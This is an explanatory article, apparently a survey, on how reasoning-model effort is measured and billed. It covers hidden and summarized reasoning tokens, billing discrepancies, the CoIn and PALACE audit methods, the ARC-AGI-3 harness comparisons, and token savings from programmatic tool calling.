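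Berdoz and colleagues also ran four models on 21 kinds of puzzle. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both solved 43.8%, but Kimi averaged 36,343 tokens and DeepSeek 23,038. GPT-5 solved 54.3% and averaged 12,867 tokens. As the puzzles got harder, all four models wrote more and solved fewer. At the hardest level, Kimi averaged 61,307 tokens and solved 1%. A high token count can therefore mean that a model is having difficulty.

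The maps of claims are approximate. When the researchers checked 200 of the inferences by hand, 75.5% were fully correct by a strict standard under which one missing premise was an error. They could map only the open models' reasoning, because closed models' reasoning is usually hidden.

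## Hidden and summarized reasoning: attempts to count what users cannot see

Companies that sell proprietary models usually report how many reasoning tokens a model wrote but don't show the reasoning. The hidden part is often most of the output. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token on four of OpenAI's models, so users could read only about 2% to 4% of the output they paid for. Companies hide the reasoning partly because it is long and full of false starts, and partly because competitors could train their own models on it.

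### Four quantities in one response

The sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists 348 output tokens, of which 312 are reasoning tokens. Anthropic bills for all 312 at the same rate as the answer, but the user sees only the answer, which is about 36 tokens long, unless they ask for a reasoning summary. The summary is a shortened rewrite of the reasoning, and its length is not in the record.

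According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary. Anthropic doesn't charge for the summary, so the computation used to write it appears in neither the token count nor the bill.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (2025 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning generated | Itemized within the output total | Itemized within the output total | Counted separately from output |
| Reasoning billed | All of it, as output | All of it, as output | All of it, added to output |
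| Reasoning summary | On request | On request for newer models | On request |
| Text displayed | Answer and any summary | Answer and any summary | Answer and any summary |

Google charged for both the output tokens and the thinking tokens (its name for reasoning tokens) in a Gemini 2.5 response, according to documentation quoted in a reply to *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?* on its developer forum. A reply in another thread there, *Pricing for Gemini 2.5 API*, points out that users paid for the full reasoning, not for any summary they received.

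OpenAI and Anthropic include reasoning in their output totals, whereas Google's wording treats reasoning and output as separate counts. Suppose a model uses 900 tokens to reason and 100 to answer. OpenAI or Anthropic would report 1,000 output tokens, but under Google's wording the report would show 100 output tokens and 900 thinking tokens. Someone who compared only the output figures would wrongly conclude that the Gemini model had generated a tenth as many tokens.

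OpenAI's output total can also include a few hidden tokens that are not reasoning, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. Subtracting the reasoning tokens from the total therefore gives only an approximate length for the answer.

Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each response so that the user's software can send it back in later requests, but users can't read it. Some newer Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls. Users see only summaries of these notes, but the full notes count toward the output total.

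### The Nous Research study

Reporting was less consistent in mid-2025. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared open-weight and proprietary models on 19 questions and ran each question five times per model.

Five of the 19 questions asked for a one-word fact, such as the capital of Australia, and should need no reasoning. Six were maths problems: four from a well-known American competition and altered versions of two of those. The other eight were logic puzzles, including standard and altered versions of two famous ones. The alterations tested whether a model that had memorized a solution would reason for less time.

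Nous Research measured effort in completion tokens, the billed total for reasoning and answer together, because the proprietary models' reasoning was hidden. To check how much of that total users could see, it plotted the characters each model returned, including any reasoning text, against the tokens billed. The slope of the line is the number of extra characters a user receives for each extra token billed.

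| Models | Characters shown per billed token | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 3 to 3.4 | Full reasoning |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | Nearly full reasoning |
| Gemini models | About 1 | Reasoning condensed to about a third |
| OpenAI and other Claude models | 0.3 | Short summary |

Gemini's summaries grew in proportion to the billed tokens, so their length gave some idea of how much reasoning the model had done. Summaries from the OpenAI and newer Claude models hardly changed in length as the reasoning got longer, so a short summary could represent any amount of reasoning.

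Nous Research found that the separate reasoning token counts reported by some interfaces were unreliable. For Claude models, the count covered only the summary of the reasoning. For some other models, it was sometimes larger than the token count for the whole completion.

The reasoning count was larger than the completion total, so one of the two numbers was wrong if the total included the reasoning, but both could have been right if it covered only the answer, as in Google's wording. Nearly all the requests went through OpenRouter, so some of the errors may have arisen there rather than with the companies that made the models.

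When a reported number failed its checks, Nous Research estimated the reasoning with one of two formulas. If the response contained no reasoning text, it used

reasoning tokens = completion tokens − answer characters / 3.1

At an average of 3.1 characters per token, a 310-character answer is about 100 tokens, so a 1,000-token completion containing it has about 900 reasoning tokens. The actual ratio varies, but when the answer is a small part of the output, an error in its estimated token count barely changes the result.

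If the response did contain reasoning text, the formula was

reasoning tokens = completion tokens × reasoning characters / all characters shown

This works when the text is the complete reasoning. If it is only a summary, the result can be far too low. In the same example, a 310-character summary would make up half of the text shown, and the formula would give 500 reasoning tokens instead of 900.

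Nous Research divided each model's completion tokens by those of the proprietary models that used the fewest tokens on the same question. Open-weight models used about three times as many tokens on the knowledge questions and less than twice as many on the maths and logic questions. Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many on the knowledge questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is also open-weight, but it used the fewest tokens of any model on those questions.

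Altering the maths problems hardly changed the token counts, which suggests that the models were working out the answers rather than recalling them. Altering the logic puzzles, however, raised the counts a lot. The longest reasoning was for a puzzle with no solution, where models tried many approaches before giving up.

The ratios are rough because they come from only 19 questions. Nous Research also chose problems that models could finish within 30,000 tokens, which may have hidden larger gaps on harder ones. The results describe models of 2025, and the difference between open and proprietary models doesn't always hold. In later figures from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.4 mini wrote more tokens than two open-weight models did.

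Anthropic has since added a field to its usage record that counts the tokens in the original reasoning, not the summary. Users still pay for the full reasoning, as Anthropic's *extended thinking* stated in 2025.

However, users now see less of the text. Anthropic's changelog, *Claude Platform* (2026), dates the option to omit the summary to March 2026, and newer Claude models omit it by default. When the summary is omitted, plotting characters against billed tokens would reveal nothing about the reasoning.

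### When the total is wrong

Nous Research relied on the completion total because it determines the bill. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found cases where that total appeared to be wrong. A programmer who runs chess games between language models described one in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The model was asked for one move and replied with four characters. The record showed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens, although the request had capped output at 128,000.

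The users worked out a likely cause. GPT-5.6 returned its reasoning in blocks of about 512 tokens, and the total seemed to include the running sum again at the end of every block. For blocks of equal size, this gives

reported output = A + R + R × (k + 1)/2

where A is the number of answer tokens, R the number of reasoning tokens and k the number of blocks. Another user's request had 4 answer tokens and 3,624 reasoning tokens in 7 blocks. The formula gives 4 + 3,624 + 14,496 = 18,124, which is exactly what the record showed. Longer reasoning has more blocks, so the overcount grows roughly with the square of the reasoning length.

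The time each request took also supports the lower figure. If the chess request had produced 466,818 tokens, the model would have written about 2,000 tokens a second for nearly four minutes. Based on the reasoning count, the programmer's GPT-5.6 requests all ran at 60 to 92 tokens a second.

The bills were based on the higher figure. The programmer estimated that OpenAI had charged about $320 for output that should have cost about $36. In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, another user reported a $250 charge for one request. The record showed 16 million output tokens, though the reasoning had stopped at 128,000. Reasoning of that length would fill 250 blocks, and the formula also gives about 16 million tokens for that many blocks.

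These are users' own measurements, but several people found the same pattern on separate accounts. OpenAI staff asked for details and escalated the reports. The pattern looks like an accounting error rather than deliberate overcharging. Users could spot it because the two numbers in the record disagreed. If the reasoning count had been too high by the same amount, the numbers would have matched, and the only signs of an error would have been the breached cap and the implausible speed.

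### Checking hidden counts with CoIn

Researchers have proposed ways to check a token count without revealing the reasoning. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider commits to a particular set of tokens and an outside auditor tests samples from it.

The provider divides the reasoning into blocks. It then runs a small model, chosen by the auditor, that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each token gets a fingerprint made of two such lists, one for the token and one for its block. The provider turns every fingerprint into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes at all. It then hashes these codes together in pairs, repeating until only one remains, and gives that final code to the auditor.

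When a user questions a bill, the auditor asks for the fingerprints of some randomly chosen tokens and the other hashes needed to recompute the final hash. If the reasoning has 1,024 tokens, checking one of them takes ten other hashes, because ten rounds of pairing reduce 1,024 hashes to one. If the recomputed hash matches the original, the token belonged to the set the provider committed to. A provider that simply reported a larger number would have no fingerprints for the extra tokens.

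A provider could still add meaningless tokens and fingerprint those, so CoIn also tests whether the content is plausible. One small neural network scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores how well the block fits the answer. The audit first checks 30% of the blocks, then checks more if those fail.

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, to which they had added fake tokens. With three fake tokens for every real one, the better version of CoIn detected an average of up to 94.7% of cases. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, the rate was 40.1%.

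CoIn can also raise false alarms. When tested separately, its two networks wrongly flagged about 17% and 12% of honest samples, partly because real reasoning contains abandoned attempts and side calculations that have little to do with the final answer. If an honest provider fails the whole audit, it may have to reveal the reasoning to clear itself.

The method assumes that the provider cooperates and makes its fingerprints from the reasoning the model actually produced. It also assumes that providers will let the auditor see some of the tokens and a numerical description of each block it checks.

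### Predicting the length with PALACE

A user might instead estimate how much reasoning a question should have needed. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents PALACE, a system that does this from the prompt and the answer alone. Unlike CoIn, it requires nothing from the provider during an audit.

PALACE uses small language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They learn from examples that contain a prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. Training rewards each prediction by

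reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted length − true length| / true length)

so a prediction that is off by 20% earns 0.8, and one that is off by 100% or more earns nothing. A separate component sorts each prompt into maths, coding, medicine or general questions and picks a version of the predictor trained for that subject. If the provider's count is too far from the prediction, PALACE flags it.

Wang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. For a request with 2,624 reasoning tokens, any prediction from about 1,760 to 3,490 would count. By this standard, a version with 1.5 billion parameters correctly predicted the length for 88% of general questions, 64% of maths questions, 60% of medical questions and 58% of coding questions.

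Errors on single requests partly cancel out when many requests are added together. The same version of PALACE predicted totals within 5% of the true total for general questions, 7% for maths, 8% for coding and 17% for medicine. PALACE is therefore better suited to checking a month of bills than a single bill, but it could easily miss a steady overcount of 5%.

PALACE assumes that the provider will release genuine examples of its models' reasoning to train on. The examples also have to match the model and effort setting in use. On OckBench, GPT-5.5 wrote about eight times as many tokens at extra-high effort as at low effort, so a predictor trained on one setting would be badly wrong on the other. The tests used DeepSeek models, whose open reasoning made the true lengths available, rather than the proprietary models PALACE is meant to audit.

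*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can defeat audits of this kind, including both CoIn and PALACE.

### Correct counts of text nobody can inspect

A false count, like the apparent one for GPT-5.6, includes tokens the model never produced. Preventing false counts would make bills more trustworthy, but even correct counts of hidden reasoning are hard to compare across models.

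Hidden reasoning makes token counts hard to compare because nobody outside the company can recount it with a reference tokenizer. Counting the summary instead doesn't work, because another model wrote it in different words. If two companies each correctly report 10,000 reasoning tokens, users can't tell which model wrote more text.

Users also can't check hidden reasoning for padding. Nous Research gave DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b a problem about the number of apples on six trees, and DeepSeek averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens while gpt-oss averaged 268. Both models' reasoning is open, so anyone can see why the counts differed. DeepSeek wrote in full sentences and kept rechecking an answer it had already found, while gpt-oss used clipped phrases and checked less. If the reasoning had been hidden, users would have seen only the two counts and might have mistaken the larger one for a sign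 of deeper work.

A provider could inflate a token count without misreporting it. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun and colleagues point out that a provider could add an instruction to think in as many steps as possible. The model would generate every extra token, so the count would be accurate even if the extra reasoning added nothing to the answer.

Users can still run the same tasks at a lower effort setting to see whether the extra reasoning improves the answers. But this compares a model only with itself, so it can't show whether 10,000 hidden tokens from one company's model contain as much useful work as 10,000 from another's.

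## One model, two harnesses: tokens and actions on ARC-AGI-3

In July 2026, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games while cutting its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI kept the same model and tokenizer and changed only the harness, which controls what the model reads before each move.

### A benchmark that counts moves

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, and are described in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The game then waits for the next move, however long that takes. Players get no instructions and no stated goal, so they have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

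ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games. They have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that explore unknown environments. ARC Prize keeps another 110 games private and bases its official scores on 55 of them, the "semi-private" set.

The score for a completed level compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the baseline and a is the agent's count. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the baseline is roughly the median count among those who finished the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating the baseline.

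Later levels are worth more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 10%. ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level. This saves money and has little effect on the score, since finishing at that point would earn only 4% for the level.

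*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that only inputs to the game, including level restarts, count as actions.

*ARC-AGI-3* considers several resources an intelligent player might save, including time, computation and the number of situations it has to see. It counts actions partly because people and models both take them. People don't produce tokens, so a token count has no human baseline. Counting actions also penalizes an agent that tries everything until something works. A move in a game is the same unit for every model, whatever its tokenizer or writing style, which avoids the problems described earlier.

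### Working out the game again at every move

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test, in a run that cost close to $20,000 according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten commercial video games, so its researchers looked at how the model had played. It spent a long time on each move and made little progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this to what the harness removed from the model's history.

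Before each move, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote hidden reasoning, then replied with an action and perhaps a brief note. The harness kept the action and the note but discarded the reasoning. On the next move, the model could see what it had done but not the plan behind it, and had to work out the game again.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses 2,000 tokens to work out how a game works and 400 to choose each move. If the harness discards the reasoning after each move, the model has to repeat it, and 50 moves take 50 × 2,400 = 120,000 output tokens. If the harness keeps the reasoning, they take 2,000 + 50 × 400 = 22,000. Discarding the reasoning can therefore multiply the token count by more than five without changing the number of actions.

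The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64 by 64 frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most 42 frames. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a level that takes people about 50 moves. By the end of such a level, the history no longer included the start of the level or the earlier levels that had introduced the rules.

OpenAI replaced both features with settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's hidden reasoning in the history for later calls. Compaction summarizes the history when it grows too long, whereas the old harness cut off the beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one-sixth as many output tokens. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official results.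 OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The company had a stake in this result. It doesn't report separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. The sixfold drop counts only output tokens. Retained reasoning goes back into the model as input on every later call until compaction shortens it, so total tokens may have fallen by much less.

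The result also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes GPT-5.5's failures to the model's difficulty compressing its observations into a theory. In one game, GPT-5.5 recognized that objects were mirrored but kept reconsidering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. However, a model that loses its reasoning after every move would probably also keep reopening the question. OpenAI's experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's trouble came from the harness.

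### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize ran a larger comparison itself when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing history, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. These are the scores and total costs on the semi-private games:

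| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

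Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

In the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort was both the cheapest and the best. It cost 32% less than the run at low effort and scored more than three times as high. ARC Prize calculates costs from public prices per token, so one model's costs roughly track its token use, although cached input is cheaper. On the OckBench questions, by contrast, GPT-5.5 wrote more tokens at each higher effort level. Each of those questions gets only one answer, whereas in a game, careful thought about one move can save several later ones.

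The limit on actions strengthens this effect. In a game with six levels, each with a human baseline of h actions, an agent that never solves the first level uses 5h actions before ARC Prize stops it. An agent that solves all six levels in half the baseline uses 3h, so it can use more tokens per action and still cost less in total. This probably explains much of the pattern in the table, but total costs alone can't confirm it.

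Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so some of the gap may be chance. Without hidden reasoning, Astra may also have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept.

A stuck agent and a successful one do different amounts of work, so totals mix the harness's effect on efficiency with its effect on success. ARC Prize also compared the harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting, across the public and semi-private games, that Astra solved in both. In these cases, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer total tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

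Astra used about twice as many tokens in one harness as in the other on games it solved in both at the same effort settings. This comparison excludes all the games Astra failed in the Standard harness, on which it probably wasted even more tokens.

Astra coped with the Standard harness partly by writing very compact notes. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms. A note like this takes a few tokens and can save the model from working out the plan again.

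### What the number of actions leaves out

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to solve the games would need much more exploration than a person.

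The action count is good evidence that Astra needed little experience of each game, but it doesn't measure how much thinking the model did before each move. According to *benchmarking agent*, ARC Prize's documentation for its test software, a structured reply must contain exactly one action. The score doesn't depend on how many reasoning tokens precede that action, so in the invented example of 50 moves, the runs with 120,000 and 22,000 output tokens would get equal scores.

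An agent can also reduce its moves by reasoning more. If it can predict what a move will do, it might consider a hundred sequences of moves in its reasoning and enter only the one that works. In a separate harness with code execution, Astra wrote its own programs to solve some games. The action count doesn't include an agent's reasoning or the thinking human players do before they move.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra's run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline but cost roughly 25 times as much per game. The two prices cover different things, since most of the testers' fee pays for their time. The electricity equivalent of the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

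Action counts also stop distinguishing between runs once most levels are at or above the human baseline. Astra's six Provider Adapter scores lie within 3.2 points of each other, but the most expensive run cost 35% more than the cheapest. ARC Prize plots cost next to score on its leaderboard, which shows some of the differences that the score leaves out.

### The dispute over a fair harness

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles something new without help from people who know the test, and a harness can supply that help. In early trials, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores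 from engineered harnesses are weak evidence of general ability, because the gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

A shared minimal harness also makes it simpler to compare different companies' models. Every model gets the same prompt and the information it needs to solve the game, and must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions.

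OpenAI argues that the same harness can be a different test for different models. It trains its models to reason in hidden messages that stay in the conversation, and its products ChatGPT and Codex, a coding tool, also keep those messages. A harness that deletes them puts the model in a situation it doesn't meet in training or in those products. A model that puts more of its thinking in the visible reply would lose less. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with the settings their users get.

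The evidence from the Duke harness doesn't answer this objection, because that harness came from work on particular games, whereas retained reasoning and compaction are general features that any of OpenAI's developer customers can turn on. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position, because human testers could remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted much of the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to all customers. He acknowledged that giving each company different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

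The parity problem is real because, if each company's models run with that company's own memory system, a higher score may come from a better model or from a better summary of the history. The Standard harness removes this difference but penalizes models that depend on hidden reasoning by an unknown amount. ARC Prize's testing policy now treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and calls for separate, labeled results.

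The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard results with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with the Provider Adapter, which would put it behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

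ARC-AGI-3 scores are easy to misread when they are reported without the game set and harness. The Decoder's article compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure for Sol came from the public games and Opus 5's came from the semi-private ones. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a larger mismatch. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

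## Work done by tools and code: programmatic tool calling

Some harnesses let a model write and run code, and one short script can replace dozens of model calls. Token and step counts then fall because ordinary software does part of the work, and neither count includes that part.

### Checking 20 budgets

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* uses the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests and reads each employee's expenses in turn. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a script that makes all 20 requests, adds up the expenses and prints only the names of those over budget. The model then reads a few lines instead of hundreds of kilobytes.

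Anthropic gives no token counts for this example, so the counts in the table are rough estimates. They assume 2,500 tokens for each employee's records, 300 for the script and 100 for its printed result. The table leaves out the user's request, the tool descriptions and the short text of each direct tool call. It also adds a third method, in which the model requests all 20 sets of records in a single reply.

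| | One lookup at a time | 20 lookups in one reply | One script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Lookups | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Input tokens | 525,000 | 50,000 | 400 |

In the first column, the harness resends all the earlier records with every call, so the input is 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) tokens. When the model groups the lookups in one reply, it reads each record only once. With the script, the same 20 lookups run, but the model never reads the records.

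In the script version, the model makes one tool call, to run the script, and the script makes 20 more. Anthropic's records list each of the 20 as a separate tool call, labeled as coming from code, and each counts toward the customer's rate limits. A benchmark that counts only the model's own calls would record one call instead of 21.

Counting requests to Anthropic's servers can mislead too. Whenever the script needs data, it pauses until the customer's software sends the result, then continues without running the model. If the script looks up the employees one after another, the job takes 21 requests, as many as in the first column, but the model runs only during the first and the last.

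### A measured run with eight employees

Navid (2025) ran a similar check in *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, using invented records for eight engineers. Most had a travel budget of $5,000, but some could have a higher limit, which the model had to look up separately.

| | Direct tool calls | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Anthropic | 4 | 4 |
| Requests in which the model ran | 4 | 3 |
| Lookups | 15 | 12 |
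| Input tokens | 108,609 | 14,496 |
| Output tokens | 1,864 | 1,423 |
| Time | 35.4 seconds | 34.9 seconds |

Total tokens fell by 86%, while the number of requests stayed the same and the time hardly changed. In the direct run, the model requested all eight sets of expenses in one reply. The expenses added about 49,000 tokens to the history, and the model read them twice, which accounts for most of the input. Output fell by only 24%, which probably helps explain why the scripts saved so little time, since a model writes its output one token at a time.

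The two runs didn't do quite the same work. With direct calls, the model looked up six people's limits before adding up their spending. The script added up the spending first and looked up only the three limits it needed.

Both runs identified the same three people as over budget but produced different travel totals for one person. The model got $6,753.62 by reading the records itself, while the script got $9,177.88. The ten amounts the model listed add up to its total, so it had probably missed other entries worth $2,424.26. The run that used seven times as many tokens was less accurate, though this is a single trial.

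### Published savings and their conditions

One published figure for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, is a drop from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Software that uses MCP often puts a description of every available tool into the model's input. With thousands of tools, the model may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens before it reaches the user's request.

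In a November 2025 article, Anthropic describes an agent that instead browses the tools as files and opens only the descriptions it needs. The article is the source of the 150,000 and 2,000 figures, a saving of 98.7%. These figures appear to be illustrative, because Anthropic names no model or test run behind them. The saving comes from reading fewer tool descriptions, whereas the budget script saves tokens by keeping the records out of the model's context.

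In another example from the article, a user asks an agent to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a sales database. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again in the next tool call. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens. A script can copy the text without the model reading or writing any of it.

Anthropic has measured a smaller saving on web searches. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) tested two models that could write code to discard irrelevant parts of web pages before reading them. The tests used BrowseComp, which asks for single facts that are hard to find, and DeepsearchQA, which asks questions with many correct answers.

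| Test and model | Score without filtering | Score with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepsearchQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA, Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Anthropic summarizes this as 11% better performance with 24% fewer input tokens. The four gains average 11 percentage points, so the 11% refers to percentage points rather than relative improvement.

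Using fewer input tokens didn't always lower the cost. When Anthropic weighted the tokens by price, Sonnet's total fell on both tests but Opus's rose. The model has to write the filtering code in output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

The saving also depends on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8%. Each turn there needs only one or two tool calls, one after the other, so a script has little to combine and its fixed overhead outweighs the savings. A script can't save a model call when the model has to evaluate each result before choosing the next lookup.

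### Scripts can reverse a comparison between models

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) compared direct tool calls with scripts on three open-weight models. Rai fixed the analysis plan before the main test. The tasks used 42 simulated business tools for things like billing, calendars and inventory, and each model attempted 119 tasks with each method.

| Model | Tokens per task, direct | Tokens per task, scripts | Success, direct | Success, scripts |
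|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26,602 | 4,362 | 85.7% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16,779 | 5,112 | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 74,608 | 7,553 | 36.1% | 55.5% |

Qwen used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Gemma with direct calls, but fewer than Gemma with scripts. Nemotron used 4.4 times as many as Gemma with direct calls and 1.5 times as many with scripts. Which of the three models uses the fewest tokens therefore depends on whether the harness lets them write scripts.

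Part of the saving came from shorter tool lists, because models in the script condition searched for the tools they needed. Rai also tested direct calls with a short list of tools chosen by another model, and Qwen's total fell to 15,099. This drop is about half of the saving Qwen got from scripts.

The results also depended on the tool descriptions. Rai had added notes on the format of the data each tool returns, such as a list or a set of named fields. Without these notes, Gemma's success rate with scripts fell to 66.4% and Nemotron's to 16.0%, both well below their rates with direct calls, and their token use rose by more than 80%. Qwen used 37% more tokens, but its success rate barely changed. When the format isn't specified, a model often has to rewrite its script after a failed run.

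Some models use scripts poorly. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts with direct tool calls on 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Scripts did at least as well as direct calls on 11 of them. On the other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, accuracy was about 20 to 27 percentage points lower with scripts, because these models wrote the code for a line break as ordinary characters, which made their longer scripts crash.

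Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out direct calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once, but with a script it made all 100 calls in the largest test.

### A step has no fixed size

Even without scripts, models differ in how many tool calls they put into one reply. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. A typical task might be to find a time when four colleagues are free, book a room and invite them. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, so a model can complete the task through any sequence of steps.

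Grok 4.5 averaged 2.06 tool calls per turn and used 1.12 million tokens per task, counting the input and output of every model call. Models that averaged at least four calls per turn used 0.44 million. The results below come from the 265 tasks that no provider's content filter blocked.

| Model | Tool calls per task | Turns per task | Calls per turn | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 51.7 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 52.7% |
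| GPT-5.5 | 60.4 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 70.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 12.9 | 4.6 | 71.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59.0 | 30.4 | 1.9 | 64.7% |

Grok made about as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 and Kimi but took more than twice as many turns. A cap of 20 turns would stop Grok before it finished a typical task, while the other three models would finish well under the cap.

Rereading alone could produce a token gap of about this size. Suppose a task needs 60 lookups that each return 1,000 tokens. A model that makes two lookups per turn reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 input tokens, while one that makes five per turn reads 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 390,000. The ratio is 2.4, close to the 2.5 that Zheng and colleagues measured, although differences in tokenizers and verbosity must also affect the real totals.

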